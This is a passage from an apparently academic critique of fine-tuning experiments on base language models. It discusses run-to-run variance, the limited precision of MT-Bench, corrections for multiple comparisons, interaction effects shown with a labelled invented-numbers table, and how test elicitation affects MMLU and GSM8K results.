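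Using more prompts does not reduce variation between training runs. In Hewitt and colleagues' response-tuning experiments, the standard deviation over five runs was 1.7 points for OLMo-7B with the original answers and 5.3 points with the rewritten ones. With five runs in each condition, the averages would have to differ by about 2.5 points in the first case and 7.7 in the second to be distinguishable from this variation. Xie and colleagues averaged their MT-Bench scores over three rounds of answers, which reduces the noise from generating and judging answers but does not measure how much the scores would change if they trained the model again.

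MT-Bench also has only 80 questions, which limits its precision. If scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 2.5, the average has a standard error of 0.28, and two independent runs must differ by almost 0.8 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The rise from 3.57 to 7.29 is far larger than this, but most differences between teachers are much smaller.

Eight experiments with six measures each would also produce 48 comparisons, of which two or three would be significant by chance. Correcting for all 48 would raise the threshold on IFEval from 6 points to about 10. Choosing one main measure for each experiment in advance would be better, such as stopping for the experiment on endings and response ranking for the one with shuffled continuations.

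### Why the effects may not add up

The combined effect of Hewitt and colleagues' three rules was not the sum of their separate effects. The same could happen with the components of continuation data, because training changes the probability of an answer, while the tests record whether an answer appears.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that endings and tidy prose each multiply the odds of an answer by 100:

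| Odds of an answer before training | Endings only | Tidy prose only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1 to 1 | 99% | 99% | 99.99% |

Either ingredient alone appears almost useless in the first row but sufficient in the second. Each ingredient has the same effect on the odds in both rows, and only the base model differs. Researchers who tested one ingredient at a time on different base models could therefore reach opposite conclusions even though the mechanism was the same.

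The four training sets in the experiment on endings would reveal such an interaction, because they include every combination of author and ending. The interaction is

(machine-written, with ending) − (machine-written, without) − (human, with ending) + (human, without)

Since the interaction combines four scores, its standard error is twice that of a single score. With 500 prompts and scores near 36%, the interaction would have to exceed 8 points to be significant. Reporting the results as log-odds as well as percentages would help, because effects that multiply the odds are additive on that scale.

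### Why no experiment isolates knowledge

"Knowledge" could mean facts, skills or the instruction-response mapping, and none of the proposed experiments changes only one of these. Removing question-and-answer pages from a corpus also removes the facts on those pages and the practice in explaining them. Using false continuations changes the facts in the training data but doesn't remove the facts the base model has already learned, which the fine-tuned model may still state or suppress.

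The way a test gets answers out of a model can reverse the result. An and colleagues' raters rejected nearly all of untuned Llama-3.1-8B's answers, but accepted nearly all of its answers after response tuning on Alpaca. Yet the untuned model scored highest on both MMLU and GSM8K. On MMLU, it scored 63.4%, compared with 56.9% after response tuning and 59.8% after instruction tuning. On GSM8K's word problems, with eight worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 55.7%, 43.6% and 51.0%, respectively.

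A convincing case for elicitation would need several results from the same models. Training a base model on selected continuations of its own should make it answer and stop, without changing how it ranks responses or how accurately it answers factual questions when given worked examples. The same training should fail on earlier checkpoints that rank responses poorly. If ranking on same-subject pairs improved along with the answers, or if early checkpoints gained just as much, fine-tuning would be teaching more than a format.
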